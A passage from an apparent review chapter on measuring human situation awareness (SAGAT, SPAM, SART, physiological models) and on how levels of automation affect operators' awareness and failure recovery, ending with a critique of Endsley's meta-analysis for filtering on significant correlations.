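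Asking the question may change the situation. If a researcher asks Tom at 10:02 how many minutes remain, he will probably look at the gauge, see 78% and stop the filling. The researcher gets a slow but correct answer but has prevented the trip he or she wanted to study. Letting operators postpone questions creates a different bias, because they tend to answer when they are less busy, and their awareness may be better then. Moens and colleagues also report that SPAM scores correlate with workload, so a slow answer may come from an operator who has good awareness but too much to do.

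Most of the evidence suggests that stopping the work to ask questions, as SAGAT does, is less disruptive than asking them while the work continues, as SPAM does. Among the studies that Moens and colleagues cite, 6 out of 15 found that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 that checked SAGAT found such harm. However, one study of construction work found SPAM less intrusive, and some participants have complained about SAGAT's freezes.

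A freeze may change awareness even if performance stays the same. Once a researcher has asked Tom about the valve mode, Tom may well watch it for the rest of the session. Drawing questions from a large pool would reduce this problem, because he could not predict the next one. Moens and colleagues regard the questions' effect on awareness as unresolved.

Linkov and Vanžura suggest keeping both kinds of questioning to closed circuits in studies of people who drive cars remotely, because researchers cannot pause traffic on a public road. A remote driver cannot feel the car's speed or the slope of the road and may not hear an engine fault, so they also suggest asking about these things and about the quality of the connection. On public roads, they prefer eye trackers and expert observers. Most research avoids the problem by using simulators. In one review that Moens and colleagues included, only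 12% of the studies took place in real settings.

### Asking for ratings

The cheapest method is to let operators rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, they fill in a form after the task about their understanding of the situation, the demands it made on their attention and the attention they had to give. A common way to combine these is:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

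The same form works for a pilot, a nurse or Tom, without a new task analysis. But two of its three parts concern attention rather than knowledge, and the third is the operator's opinion of his own understanding. The outcome can also affect that opinion. Tom would probably rate his understanding lower after the plant had tripped.

Studies that used both SART and probes mostly found no significant correlation between SART scores and probe answers, though some found moderate ones. SART scores do correlate with workload, and self-ratings of awareness correlate with confidence. QUASA separates knowledge from confidence by asking people true-or-false questions and how sure they are of each answer. In one study that Moens and colleagues describe, people's accuracy on QUASA correlated negatively with their SART scores, while their confidence correlated positively. This is only one study, but it fits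 the general finding that self-ratings measure how well people think they understand the situation.

Linkov and Vanžura repeat Endsley's warning that poor awareness combined with high confidence may be especially dangerous. An operator who doubts his understanding of the situation can check the gauge, but a confident one may see no reason to. To find operators with this combination, a researcher would need both their own ratings of their awareness and a set of probes to test it.

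Green and colleagues recommend objective measures, and a comparison with the older system, for equipment designed to improve awareness. For other equipment that might affect it, they think well-tested ratings may be enough. This seems too lenient, because the second group includes automation that takes over a task to save labour. If such automation leaves operators less informed but no less confident, ratings are the measure most likely to miss the change. They also say, with better reason, that measurement in military operational tests is inconsistent and rarely objective.

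Expert observers can rate operators instead, often while the work is going on. This suits teams, because their members talk and point, and observers can work from video recordings when nobody can question the people involved. Hospitals use this method most, usually as part of a wider assessment of skills such as communication and leadership. Observers see only behaviour, and Tom doing his paperwork looks much like an operator who has correctly judged that he has ten minutes to spare. An observer who knows that the plant later tripped may also infer poor awareness from the trip, which is the circular reasoning that measurement was supposed to remove.

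Observers agree with each other less about awareness than about other skills. In a rating system for anaesthetists' non-technical skills, for example, agreement was lowest in the awareness category. There is also little evidence that observers' ratings match what the people they rate know. One study found a positive correlation between SAGAT scores and ratings on a scale for infantry, but it had only 14 participants.

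### What the evidence for SAGAT amounts to

The broadest assessment of these methods is the January 2026 review by Moens and colleagues, which draws on 14 reviews covering at least 477 separate studies and 38 measuring tools. They judged SAGAT the best-supported tool and called it the current gold standard, but described the evidence for most of the others as limited.

Much of the case for SAGAT rests on its "sensitivity", which was 85.5% across 152 studies. This is the share of studies in which SAGAT showed a difference in awareness that researchers expected between two conditions. For example, a study counts as a success if researchers predict that operators with a mode label will have better awareness than operators without it, and the SAGAT scores differ as predicted. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it identifies, but the SAGAT figure does not mean that SAGAT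 would identify 85.5% of operators who had lost track of the tank.

A study can also fail this test for reasons unrelated to SAGAT, which would make the figure too low. For example, the label may not have changed anyone's awareness, in which case the scores should not differ. Two other factors could make the figure too high as a guide to ordinary use. Studies that find an effect are often easier to publish, and Moens and colleagues suspect that published studies use better questions than practitioners write for themselves.

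Sensitivity rose to 94% among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, separate scores by level or question, and enough participants. Calculating from the percentages gives about 60 successes in those 64 studies and 130 in all 152, so the other 88 had about 70, or 80%. Following the protocol seems to help, but some of the gain must come from requiring enough participants, since a larger study is more likely to detect a real difference whatever measure it uses.

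The corresponding figure for SPAM was 64%. Comparing this with SAGAT's 85.5% is fairer than comparing it with the 94% found after excluding the weaker studies. Even the fairer comparison is limited, because most studies did not test both tools on the same operators, and researchers may have chosen SPAM for situations in which differences were harder to find. SACRI, a variant of SAGAT for control rooms, showed the expected difference in three of four studies, but four studies are too few to rank it.

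Evidence on reliability is weaker. A review that looked for such evidence in five SAGAT studies found it in only two, and rated it as low quality. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far the answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. Researchers often want at least 0.7. A low alpha is less of a problem for SAGAT than for a personality test, because SAGAT questions concern different facts. An operator who knows the tank level may not know the valve mode, as in the invented table. It would be more informative to know whether the same operator gets similar scores in similar situations. The reviews reported no reliability evidence for SART or SPAM.

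The evidence for SAGAT's validity may also not be fully independent. Moens and colleagues take it from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT, although those reviews summarise more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Critics dispute how she pooled the correlations between awareness and performance. Other tools are often validated by comparing them with SAGAT or with Endsley's three levels, which gives SAGAT an advantage that experiments have not justified. A tool that correctly measured some other aspect of awareness would do badly in such a comparison.

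SAGAT is still a reasonable choice for the question about Tom. If the dispute is whether he knew how long he had, asking him and checking his answer is more direct than any of the alternatives. The results depend on the quality of the questions, so Moens and colleagues want researchers to always publish theirs.

### Predicting awareness from the body

A working pilot cannot stop every few minutes to answer questions. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of awareness in eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and brain activity, which they can record without interrupting anyone. Cameras that monitor drivers rely on a similar idea.

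Eye tracking is the most common of these methods, but it doesn't consistently agree with direct questioning. In one review, four of the ten studies that compared eye measures with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation for at least one measure. Eye movements and pupil size also change with workload, emotion and lighting. Three studies of electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, all found positive correlations with answers to probes, but this is a small number of studies.

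A correlation within one set of data is also weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tested whether a model could predict awareness scores that were not used to train it. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica.) The study first appeared as a preprint and was published in a journal in April 2026.

In one study, 31 participants, most of whom had never flown an aircraft, spent 24 minutes doing four tasks at once in a NASA simulation. They watched warning lights and dials, took over steering when an autopilot failed, retuned radios on request and kept two fuel tanks within limits by switching pumps on and off. They wore six kinds of sensor, which recorded EEG, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance.

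The researchers froze the simulation 12 times and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six each on perception, comprehension and projection. They drew the questions from a bank of 91 that they had derived by goal-directed task analysis. A perception question might ask whether a pump was on, a comprehension question whether a tank's fuel was increasing, and a projection question whether the tank would fall below its lower limit within 30 seconds. Participants averaged 4.87 correct answers out of six, where guessing would give three. The researchers then adjusted the scores for question difficulty and averaged each score with its neighbours in time to reduce the noise from having so few questions.

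They built linear models on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this until every part had served as the test. They reported the results as Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

Q² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse than that.

| Score predicted | One model using all sensors | Separate model per sensor, combined | EEG and eye tracking only |
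|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Level 2 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Level 3 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| All levels | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

To check that the models had not just found patterns in noise, Smith and colleagues shuffled the awareness scores 50 times, so that they no longer matched the recordings, and built new models each time. None of these models did as well as the original ones, so the sensor data do contain some information about the scores. Smith and colleagues say that this may not yet be enough for equipment that has to react to an operator's awareness in real time.

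The best results are for the total score, which combines measures contrary to the advice in the SAGAT protocol. Scores were also averaged across freezes, which came only 1.5 to 2.5 minutes apart. These were sensible ways to get enough data from a short session, but they make the scores a less precise record of what a participant knew at a given moment. The levels of awareness were also loosely separated. One comprehension question asks whether a radio session will begin or end within the next 30 seconds, which is a projection.

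That may be partly why the results by level are unstable. The single model using all sensors predicted projection best and could not predict comprehension at all. *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors* (Shen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes models for the simpler task of sorting scores into high and low, using data from 31 people on the same simulation. These models beat every baseline except at projection, where they did not do significantly better than giving the same answer every time. In both studies, EEG and eye tracking were the most useful sensors.

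A more serious limit is that the models in the 2025 preprint were tested on new trials only from people who were also in the training data. A model can then do fairly well by recognising individuals. For instance, the models used average pupil diameter, which differs between people. If those with wide pupils happened to have good awareness, a model could learn that link without tracking anyone's awareness from minute to minute. Shuffling the scores would not reveal this if it moved them from one person to another.

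*Generalizing Predictive Models of Situation Awareness to Unseen Participants* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested predictions for new people. When the models had been trained on other trials by the same participant, their average errors were 0.74 for perception, 0.76 for comprehension and 0.69 for projection, measured in standard deviations of the scores. When the researchers left the participant out of the training data, the errors rose to 1.01, 1.06 and 0.92. Ignoring the sensors and predicting the overall average every time would give an average error of at most 1, or about 0.8 if the scores followed a bell curve. For new people, the models did worse than this at perception and comprehension, and probably at projection too.

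The researchers also found that differences between individuals accounted for much of the variation in scores. Their reported F statistic implies a share of roughly 60 to 65%. If so, simply predicting each participant's own average, without sensor data, might have matched or beaten the models in the table.

Adding information about participants' backgrounds reduced the model's errors for new people, but Smith and colleagues conclude that monitoring awareness this way still requires training data from the individual. An airline that wanted to use such a model would first have to run simulator sessions for each pilot, freezing the simulation to ask questions, and then test whether the model was still accurate in a real cockpit.

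## Simulator experiments on what automation does to awareness

Researchers can seldom compare levels of automation fairly in real plants, because plants that differ in automation also differ in staff, age and layout. In a simulator, they can give people the same job with different levels of automation, make the automation fail at a chosen moment and time how long people take to recover. They can also measure awareness separately from the outcome. The standard reference is an experiment that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995.

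### An expert system that stops working

Endsley and Kiris gave participants a car navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. They compared five levels of automation. At the lowest, participants decided everything unaided. At the second, the program recommended a decision and the participant chose. At the third, it acted only with the participant's consent, and at the fourth, it acted unless the participant vetoed it. At the highest, it decided and acted by itself while the participant watched. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

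The researchers timed these decisions. They also questioned participants about the situation and scored Level 1 and Level 2 awareness separately.

Participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked manually. Their awareness was also lower, but only at Level 2. They knew the basic facts about as well as the other participants but were worse at saying what those facts implied. The intermediate levels of control were less harmful than full automation. In the tank example, an operator with the same problem could report that the level was 78% and the valve was in fast fill, but would be slow to realise that the plant was about to trip.

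Low awareness and slow decisions, which the researchers measured separately, therefore occurred in the same conditions. This does not prove that poor comprehension slowed the decisions, because people who had only been watching also had less recent practice in deciding, which alone could have slowed them.

### Four explanations and what they predict

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, slides for a talk to aviation specialists, Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to vigilance and complacency, changed feedback, and the shift from active to passive processing. Vigilance and complacency are often grouped together because poor vigilance and complacency both leave an operator not looking at the gauge. But the two explanations lead to different predictions, so they are worth treating separately.

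If the problem is vigilance, awareness should decline with time on watch, whatever the operator thinks of the automation. Tom would know the tank level at the start of his shift but not an hour later, and a break would help him.

If complacency is the problem, operators should miss more failures after the automation has worked reliably for a long time, particularly if they have something else to do, and they should start checking again after a failure. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens describes a related error in which people follow the automation's advice without looking at the data behind it. He places both errors at Level 1 and a failure to understand what the automation is doing at Level 2.

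If passive processing explains the loss of awareness, someone who only watches the tank should understand less than someone controlling it, even if they look at every gauge, because the person in control has to combine the readings to act. Making Tom look more often would therefore give him more facts without fully restoring his understanding.

If the problem is missing feedback, as when a controller hides a slow leak, the operator should lose awareness only of what the automation hides and regain it when a display shows that information.

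Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely explanation of their results. Poor vigilance, complacency or missing feedback should each have left gaps in participants' knowledge of the basic facts, and the experiment did not find such gaps. But navigation was the participants' only task, so they had little reason to look elsewhere, and complacency was unlikely to appear.

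In a 1993 study of complacency by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did several flight tasks at once while automation monitored the engine readings. The automation's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. Those with constant reliability detected fewer of the automation's failures. A simple decline in vigilance would not explain this difference, since both groups watched for the same length of time. The researchers did not find the problem when participants had no other tasks. These results are compatible with the passive processing explanation if complacency mainly affects busy people and passive processing can affect anyone who watches automation.

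*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) gives some further support for the idea that involvement matters. In the experiment, twelve professional pilots tracked a moving target position, monitored the system and dealt with targets. Automation helped only with the targeting task. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

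The pilots responded more slowly on the monitoring task with full automation than with partial automation, even though they always did that task by hand and full automation left them with less to do. Missing feedback about targeting does not easily explain slower responses on a different task. The result fits a loss of engagement, but response time alone cannot show whether the pilots failed to look or looked without understanding. Automation also had benefits in this experiment, as tracking error was lower in both automated conditions than when the pilots did everything manually.

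Missing feedback remains the hardest explanation to isolate, because designers who automate a task usually change the display as well as the operator's role. An experiment could separate the two by having one person control the tank while another watches an identical screen. The display could not then explain any difference in what they understood, though the first person would still get extra feedback from the feel of the controls.

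### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments of this kind tend to be small, and their results vary. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey therefore combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation, whereas earlier work had mostly compared automation with no automation.

They ranked the systems using four stages of work that automation can perform: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In the control room, a computer might highlight the level gauge, work out the minutes remaining, recommend closing the valve or close it. A system counted as more automated if it helped more within a stage, at a later stage or at more stages. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, for example, an alarm that identifies the critical situation has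 a higher degree of automation than a general alarm, and a system that also advises on the response has a higher degree still.

Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual control at zero, and then ranked them by result. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so they counted two conditions as different only if the difference was statistically significant. Otherwise the conditions tied. They compared the two rankings with a correlation called Kendall's tau:

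τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √(pairs untied in ranking 1 × pairs untied in ranking 2)

Endsley and Kiris's five conditions make ten pairs. Suppose that awareness was highest with manual control, lowest with full automation, and statistically tied among the three conditions in between. Three pairs tie, and the other seven have opposite orders in the two rankings:

τ = −7 / √(10 × 7) = −0.84

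The meta-analysis gives this value for the experiment, both for awareness and for performance after the failure. Its method leaves out the size of a significant change, so a small but significant fall in awareness scores would count as much as a very large one.

Averaging tau across the experiments gave these results:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | Reported p (one-tailed) |
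|---|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Second task while automation works | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Main task after automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

With more automation, routine performance was better, but performance was worse when people had to take over. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that a taller tree falls harder. The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence on awareness is much weaker. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

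The p-values also make the evidence for losses in awareness and in performance after failure look stronger, because they come from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the expected direction. With the usual two-tailed test, the p-values would be about 0.10 for awareness and 0.06 for performance after failure. The p-value for workload looks like a mistake, because the t statistic of −1.28 that the paper reports for twelve experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11.

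A more basic problem is how the meta-analysis measured awareness. It included direct questions and self-ratings, but also errors such as failing to notice that the automation had missed something or following its wrong advice. Onnasch and colleagues took these errors as evidence of deficient awareness, which repeats the circular reasoning described earlier. They advise caution about the link between automation and awareness, but their stated reason is a lack of statistical power.

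Awareness and recovery changed together in some experiments but not in others. Both worsened with more automation in Endsley and Kiris's experiment and in two others. In an experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, performance after failure scored −1, the worst score the method allows, with no detected effect on awareness. People may have known what was happening but lacked the practice to deal with it, or the measure may have missed gaps in their awareness.

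### Choosing what to do

In six of the 18 experiments, some systems only informed people about the situation, while others also helped select an action. Onnasch and colleagues found a sharper trade-off in these six. Tau was +0.68 for routine performance. For performance after failure, it was −0.90, compared with −0.34 in the whole set.

They argue that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation. If a display shows Tom "fast fill, five minutes left", he doesn't have to calculate the time, but he still has to relate it to the trip limit and decide when to stop. If a controller decides for him, he no longer has a reason to relate the two. They compare this to the generation effect in memory research, in which people remember material better if they produce it themselves instead of reading it. Advice about what is happening is on the safer side of their boundary, but advice about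 what to do is not, even if the person is free to reject it.

The argument is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, with values of −0.82 and −1. Two people who worked on the meta-analysis also worked on both experiments. The researchers looked for the boundary only after seeing the main results, so it also needs a test on new data.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) divided the control of a changing simulated task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty people did the task at different levels of automation, with several failures along the way. They recovered worse from a failure if the computer had been implementing the decisions. But their awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, the opposite of what the generation effect would suggest.

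Endsley's slides also give recovery times for ten levels of automation. People recovered most slowly when they had queued tasks for the computer to carry out. They had made the choices themselves, but earlier, and having made a decision does not keep a person up to date as the process changes. For Tom, this would be like deciding at 9:30 that the computer should stop the filling at 10:08, then having to take over at 10:03.

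Onnasch and colleagues also question the common advice to use a medium degree of automation. If each increase helps somewhat in routine work but hurts somewhat after a failure, there may be no best point in the middle. Endsley and Kiris's results support the narrower claim that intermediate control was better than full automation when their expert system failed.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley generalised from this research in what she calls the automation conundrum, first published in 2017. The more automation designers add to a system, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She restates the conundrum in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) and explains that "more" can mean more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation or longer sequences of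 tasks.

The meta-analysis supports the claim that higher levels of automation make recovery harder, though it used few experiments. It provides little evidence about reliability, because Onnasch and colleagues ranked systems by how much they did, not by how often they failed. More of the evidence on reliability comes from experiments such as the one that compared constant and varying reliability in automated engine monitoring. Ranking systems by level also cannot show what happens when an operator uses the same system for years.

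Even if the conundrum is true, better automation can still reduce accidents. Suppose one controller fails ten times a year and Tom deals with nine of the failures, so the plant trips once a year. Its replacement fails only once a year, but Tom is now so much less aware of the plant's state that he handles only half of the failures. The plant then trips once every two years, even though Tom is a worse backup. The conundrum is more worrying if the rare failures are also more severe, or if the designers justified the new controller by assuming that Tom would still handle nine in ten.

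Some experiments do not fit the conundrum. Awareness rose with more automation in Endsley and Kaber's experiment and in their later one. Four others in the meta-analysis found no effect on awareness, and one of these, by Metzger and Parasuraman, found no effect on any of the six outcomes. The two increases are stronger evidence against the conundrum than the non-significant results, because a small experiment can miss a real effect.

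Automation likely increases awareness in some cases by freeing people to look at other things. Bainbridge had already reported that people did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. Endsley now accepts that automation may make awareness more variable, better at some times and worse at others. This makes the conundrum more believable but harder to test, because an average score could stay the same while people spent more time very well informed and more time dangerously uninformed. Only repeated questions at well-chosen moments would reveal the change.

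In a reply to David Kaber, the process-control researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the meta-analysis's ranking method and report that models based on levels of automation predicted little in about twenty years of realistic simulator studies in their field. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks do not carry over to complex ones. They would rather build design principles from observations in realistic settings than deduce performance from a general model.

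Their objection matters because control rooms are one place engineers would want to apply the conundrum. But the objection does not show that operators stay in the loop, because trained crews in a realistic control room can talk to one another, follow procedures and check several displays, and any of these might hide a loss of awareness caused by automation. Still, the experience of process-control researchers is a good reason not to read the tau values as predictions for a particular plant.

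### Getting back behind the wheel

Driving simulators show handover clearly because the automation can issue a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. Such requests are mainly a feature of conditional automation (SAE Level 3), in which the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver may stop watching but must be ready to respond. With partial automation, the driver must watch all the time and may get no warning.

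In one simulator experiment, the request to take over came either five or seven seconds before the car reached an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases. With five seconds, however, more of them braked and they had less time to check their blind spots. With seven, they used some of the extra time to decide what to do and braked suddenly less often.

At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), the shorter warning comes 150 metres before the obstacle and the longer one 210 metres before it. A driver who takes the wheel after two seconds has travelled 60 metres, which leaves three seconds and 90 metres after the shorter warning, or five seconds and 150 metres after the longer one. In that time, the driver has to check whether the next lane is empty and whether a car behind is closing, and choose between braking and steering. A researcher who timed only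 how long the driver took to touch the wheel would record a success in both cases.

The time a driver takes to grip the wheel is therefore a poor measure of the time they need to regain awareness. A driver who knows they are not yet fully aware of the traffic may sensibly brake to gain time, but braking can also cause a collision if the driver has not noticed a lorry close behind. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the driver saw and understood, as well as when the car slowed.

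Visual tasks before the request, such as reading, also take drivers' eyes off the road more than listening does and lead to slower, less stable takeovers. It is less clear whether partial automation makes drivers look away more. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on both glances and workload as mixed.

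*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the hazard affects the takeover. Each participant met a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash with no extra task, while holding a conversation, and while doing a task that loaded working memory. The researchers measured the car's movements and the drivers' heart rate variability, skin conductance and activity at the front of the brain. Drivers also rated their workload.

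The type of hazard affected how people drove more than the secondary tasks did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while drivers responded to the crashes faster and more steadily. The secondary tasks had varied effects on physiological measures and ratings.

Situational awareness may explain this result. A driver approaching a stationary crash has to see that the lane is blocked, while one approaching a pedestrian also has to predict where that person will be in a few seconds, which is projection. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, because it measured driving, workload and bodily state, not what drivers knew. A longer manoeuvre around a pedestrian is also not necessarily worse, since the driver may have waited for the pedestrian to finish crossing.

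Both secondary tasks mainly occupied the mind, and a driver can talk while looking at the road, so their small effects do not show that distraction is harmless. An experiment with a phone screen could have a different result. Azimi and colleagues' finding is more useful as a warning against certifying a single takeover time as safe. A time that is ample for a stationary obstacle may be too short when the driver has to predict what someone will do.

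### Watching cars and drones

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested supervisors who were not in the driver's seat. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and drone. The car had eight other vehicles around it. The drone had fourteen, at three heights, so participants also had to keep track of what was above and below it.

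After about ten seconds of normal travel, up to three surrounding vehicles or drones converged on the one being watched. They started about 50 metres away and moved at 15 metres a second, so the supervisor had little more than three seconds before they arrived. Participants watched screens, wore a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or did both. They did three trials in each of the six combinations, then reported the hazards and rated their awareness and workload.

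Participants rated their awareness lower on the SART questionnaire, and their workload higher, when they monitored drones. Wang and colleagues reported the questionnaire's three parts separately, which is better than giving only a total. Demand on attention was higher for drones and understanding was lower, while the supply of attention did not explain the difference.

SART subtracts demand, so the drone's lower score partly reflects that people found the task more demanding. The lower ratings of understanding are more relevant, though they are still self-ratings. Wang and colleagues chose SART because freezing such short trials to ask questions would have disrupted them. The order in which people monitored cars and drones was also not fully balanced, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

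Self-ratings can be hard to interpret, as the vest results show. People rated their awareness higher with only the vest's vibrations than with only the screens. The vibrations may have given them exactly the information they needed, which was where the hazards were. They could also have felt better informed because they had fewer things to attend to. Someone with no view of the road would know little about a hazard that the vest failed to detect.

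Participants found supervising in three dimensions harder than supervising on the ground. Nobody controlled the car or drone manually for comparison, so the experiment cannot show whether automation reduced awareness. Participants also could not take control, so it cannot show whether those with better ratings would have intervened sooner.

### Failures that people expect

To measure how people recover from an automation failure, an experimenter has to make the automation fail, usually within a short session. Suppose a participant meets three failures in an hour. An operator who works 1,800 hours a year with a controller that fails once in five years meets one failure in 9,000 hours. The participant sees failures 27,000 times as often and so has good reason to keep checking the gauges.

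Wickens distinguishes these familiar failures from "black swans", which are so rare that the person facing one has never met one before. A participant's first failure is usually the closest a laboratory gets to a black swan, but each participant has only one. Averaging it with later failures would probably make people look better prepared than they are in real work. Even before the first failure, participants may suspect that something will go wrong, because they have volunteered for an experiment.

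Short sessions also tend to understate the problem. Ten seconds of watching cannot test a decline in vigilance that takes half an hour, and no single session can test the loss of manual skill over years. But a short experiment can also exaggerate how badly people understand an automated system, because newcomers have had little time to learn what it does. Some of their confusion after a failure might disappear with a month's experience.

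Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. The other four used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, or experts such as pilots. Onnasch and colleagues did not find that experience changed the trade-off, but with only three experiments on experts, they had little chance of detecting a difference. Experienced operators have better mental models and may recover faster. Their trust in the automation may also rest on years of reliable service, which students don't experience in a short experiment.

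The lack of danger in a simulator could bias the results either way. Participants may look away more readily than on a real motorway because they lose nothing in a crash, but they also don't feel the fear that could make a real driver freeze or grab the wheel too hard. They also know that somebody is watching them, and many try to do well at the task. A driver alone on a familiar road has no observer and may have made the same journey hundreds of times without needing to take over.

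## Pooled studies: how well awareness predicts performance

If awareness helps people control a process, operators who score higher on an awareness test should usually control it better. Researchers can rarely measure how much better from one simulator experiment, because most have few participants, so several have pooled the results of many experiments. They agree that the link is positive on average, but Mica Endsley's estimate of its strength is more than 50% larger than the one her critics calculated from mostly the same papers.

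Both sides express the link between awareness and performance as a correlation, r. It is 1 if performance rises with awareness in an exact straight line, 0 if the two have no straight-line relationship, and negative if people with greater awareness tend to perform worse. Psychologists conventionally call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

### Endsley's review

Endsley (2021) reviewed 243 studies of SAGAT, SPAM and their variants, which are methods of measuring awareness by questioning operators about the situation during a task, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. Endsley concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. The mean correlations with performance were 0.46 for SAGAT, 0.41 for SPAM and 0.53 for questions asked at the end of a trial.

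Only some of the 243 studies contributed to these averages. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), a critique of the review, counted 46 published papers in the review's part on performance. Most of the critics worked for the US Army Research Laboratory. They objected mainly to how Endsley chose which correlations to average.

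Most of the papers reported several correlations because they covered several aspects of awareness or used several measures of performance. Endsley reasoned that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, and so looked for papers in which at least one measure of awareness predicted at least one measure of performance. A paper scored 1 if it contained at least one statistically significant positive correlation, 0.5 if its best result was only marginally significant, and 0 otherwise. To find the average correlation, Endsley used only the significant and marginally significant results.

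The reasoning is partly sensible. Whether Tom knows the valve mode should affect how soon he stops the filling, but there is no reason for it to affect how neatly he keeps the log, so a researcher could leave out the log before seeing any results. Endsley's rule instead leaves out any result that was not significant. If knowledge of the valve mode had failed to predict when operators stopped the filling, the rule would have left out that result too, even though it would be the strongest evidence against the theory.

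### What the filter does to the numbers

The typical paper in the critics' data had 24 participants and three correlations. With 24 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to be significant in the one-tailed test that Endsley used, or about 0.27 to be marginally significant. If such a study found correlations of 0.12, 0.23 and 0.52, their average would be 0.29. Endsley's method would keep only the last one, so the study would enter the review with a correlation of 0.52 and a perfect score for prediction.

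If every included correlation must exceed 0.27, their average will also exceed 0.27, whatever the true correlation is. The table shows what standard sampling theory predicts for studies of 24 people if every study has the same true correlation and the filter keeps only significant positive results. The last column assumes that a paper's three correlations are independent.

| True correlation | Share of results that are significant | Average of the significant results | Chance of at least one in three |
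|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.42 | 14% |
| 0.29 | 41% | 0.47 | 79% |
| 0.46 | 75% | 0.52 | 98% |

The average after filtering hardly changes as the true correlation rises from 0 to 0.46. Endsley's overall average, which Bakdash and colleagues calculated as 0.46, is therefore very weak evidence of how strongly awareness and performance are correlated. If the filter also lets marginal results through, a medium true correlation of 0.29 gives a filtered average of about 0.42, which is close to Endsley's figure.

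The last column comes from the critics' power calculation. If a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance, the probability that three independent tests all miss it is 0.59³, or about 21%. About 79% of papers with three such tests would therefore have at least one significant result. Correlations from the same participants are not independent, which probably makes this figure too high for a paper with three of them, but many papers had more than three. A medium correlation would thus produce a large share of papers with at least one significant result.

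Still, the share of successful papers is evidence of some link. If the true correlation were zero, only about 14% of papers with three correlations would have a success by chance, and about 40% of papers with ten. Selective publication could raise these percentages, but it would have to be severe to explain success in nearly all the papers.

### Putting the missing results back

Bakdash and colleagues found 241 correlations reported in enough detail to pool, from 38 of the 46 papers. Fewer than half of these correlations (117) were statistically significant. A model that included all 241, and accounted for many coming from the same paper, gave a mean correlation of 0.29. Endsley's average was 56% higher, based on unrounded figures.

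They also estimated how much the true correlation varies between situations, and put 95% of cases between −0.19 and 0.66. Better-informed people may therefore do slightly worse in some tasks, while awareness may predict performance strongly in others. This range does not fit well with their claim that about 222 of the 241 effects (92%) fell below 0.46. If true correlations follow a bell curve with those limits, roughly 80% would be below 0.46. Even then, Endsley's average would be much too high as a summary of the literature.

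The critics acknowledged that the figure of 0.29 also has problems. They kept some poor papers to make the comparison with Endsley's review fair. Ten papers, with 79 of the 241 correlations, had measured the same people repeatedly but treated the measurements as coming from different people. One of these had ten participants but reported a correlation of 0.32 as significant because it ran the test as though there were 54. With ten participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant.

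The critics also found 139 correlations, in 14 papers, that the researchers had clearly tested but either did not report or described only as non-significant. If all of these were zero, a simple average over the 380 results would be about 0.18. The real average is probably higher, because a non-significant correlation in a small study can easily be 0.2, but the omissions suggest that 0.29 is too high.

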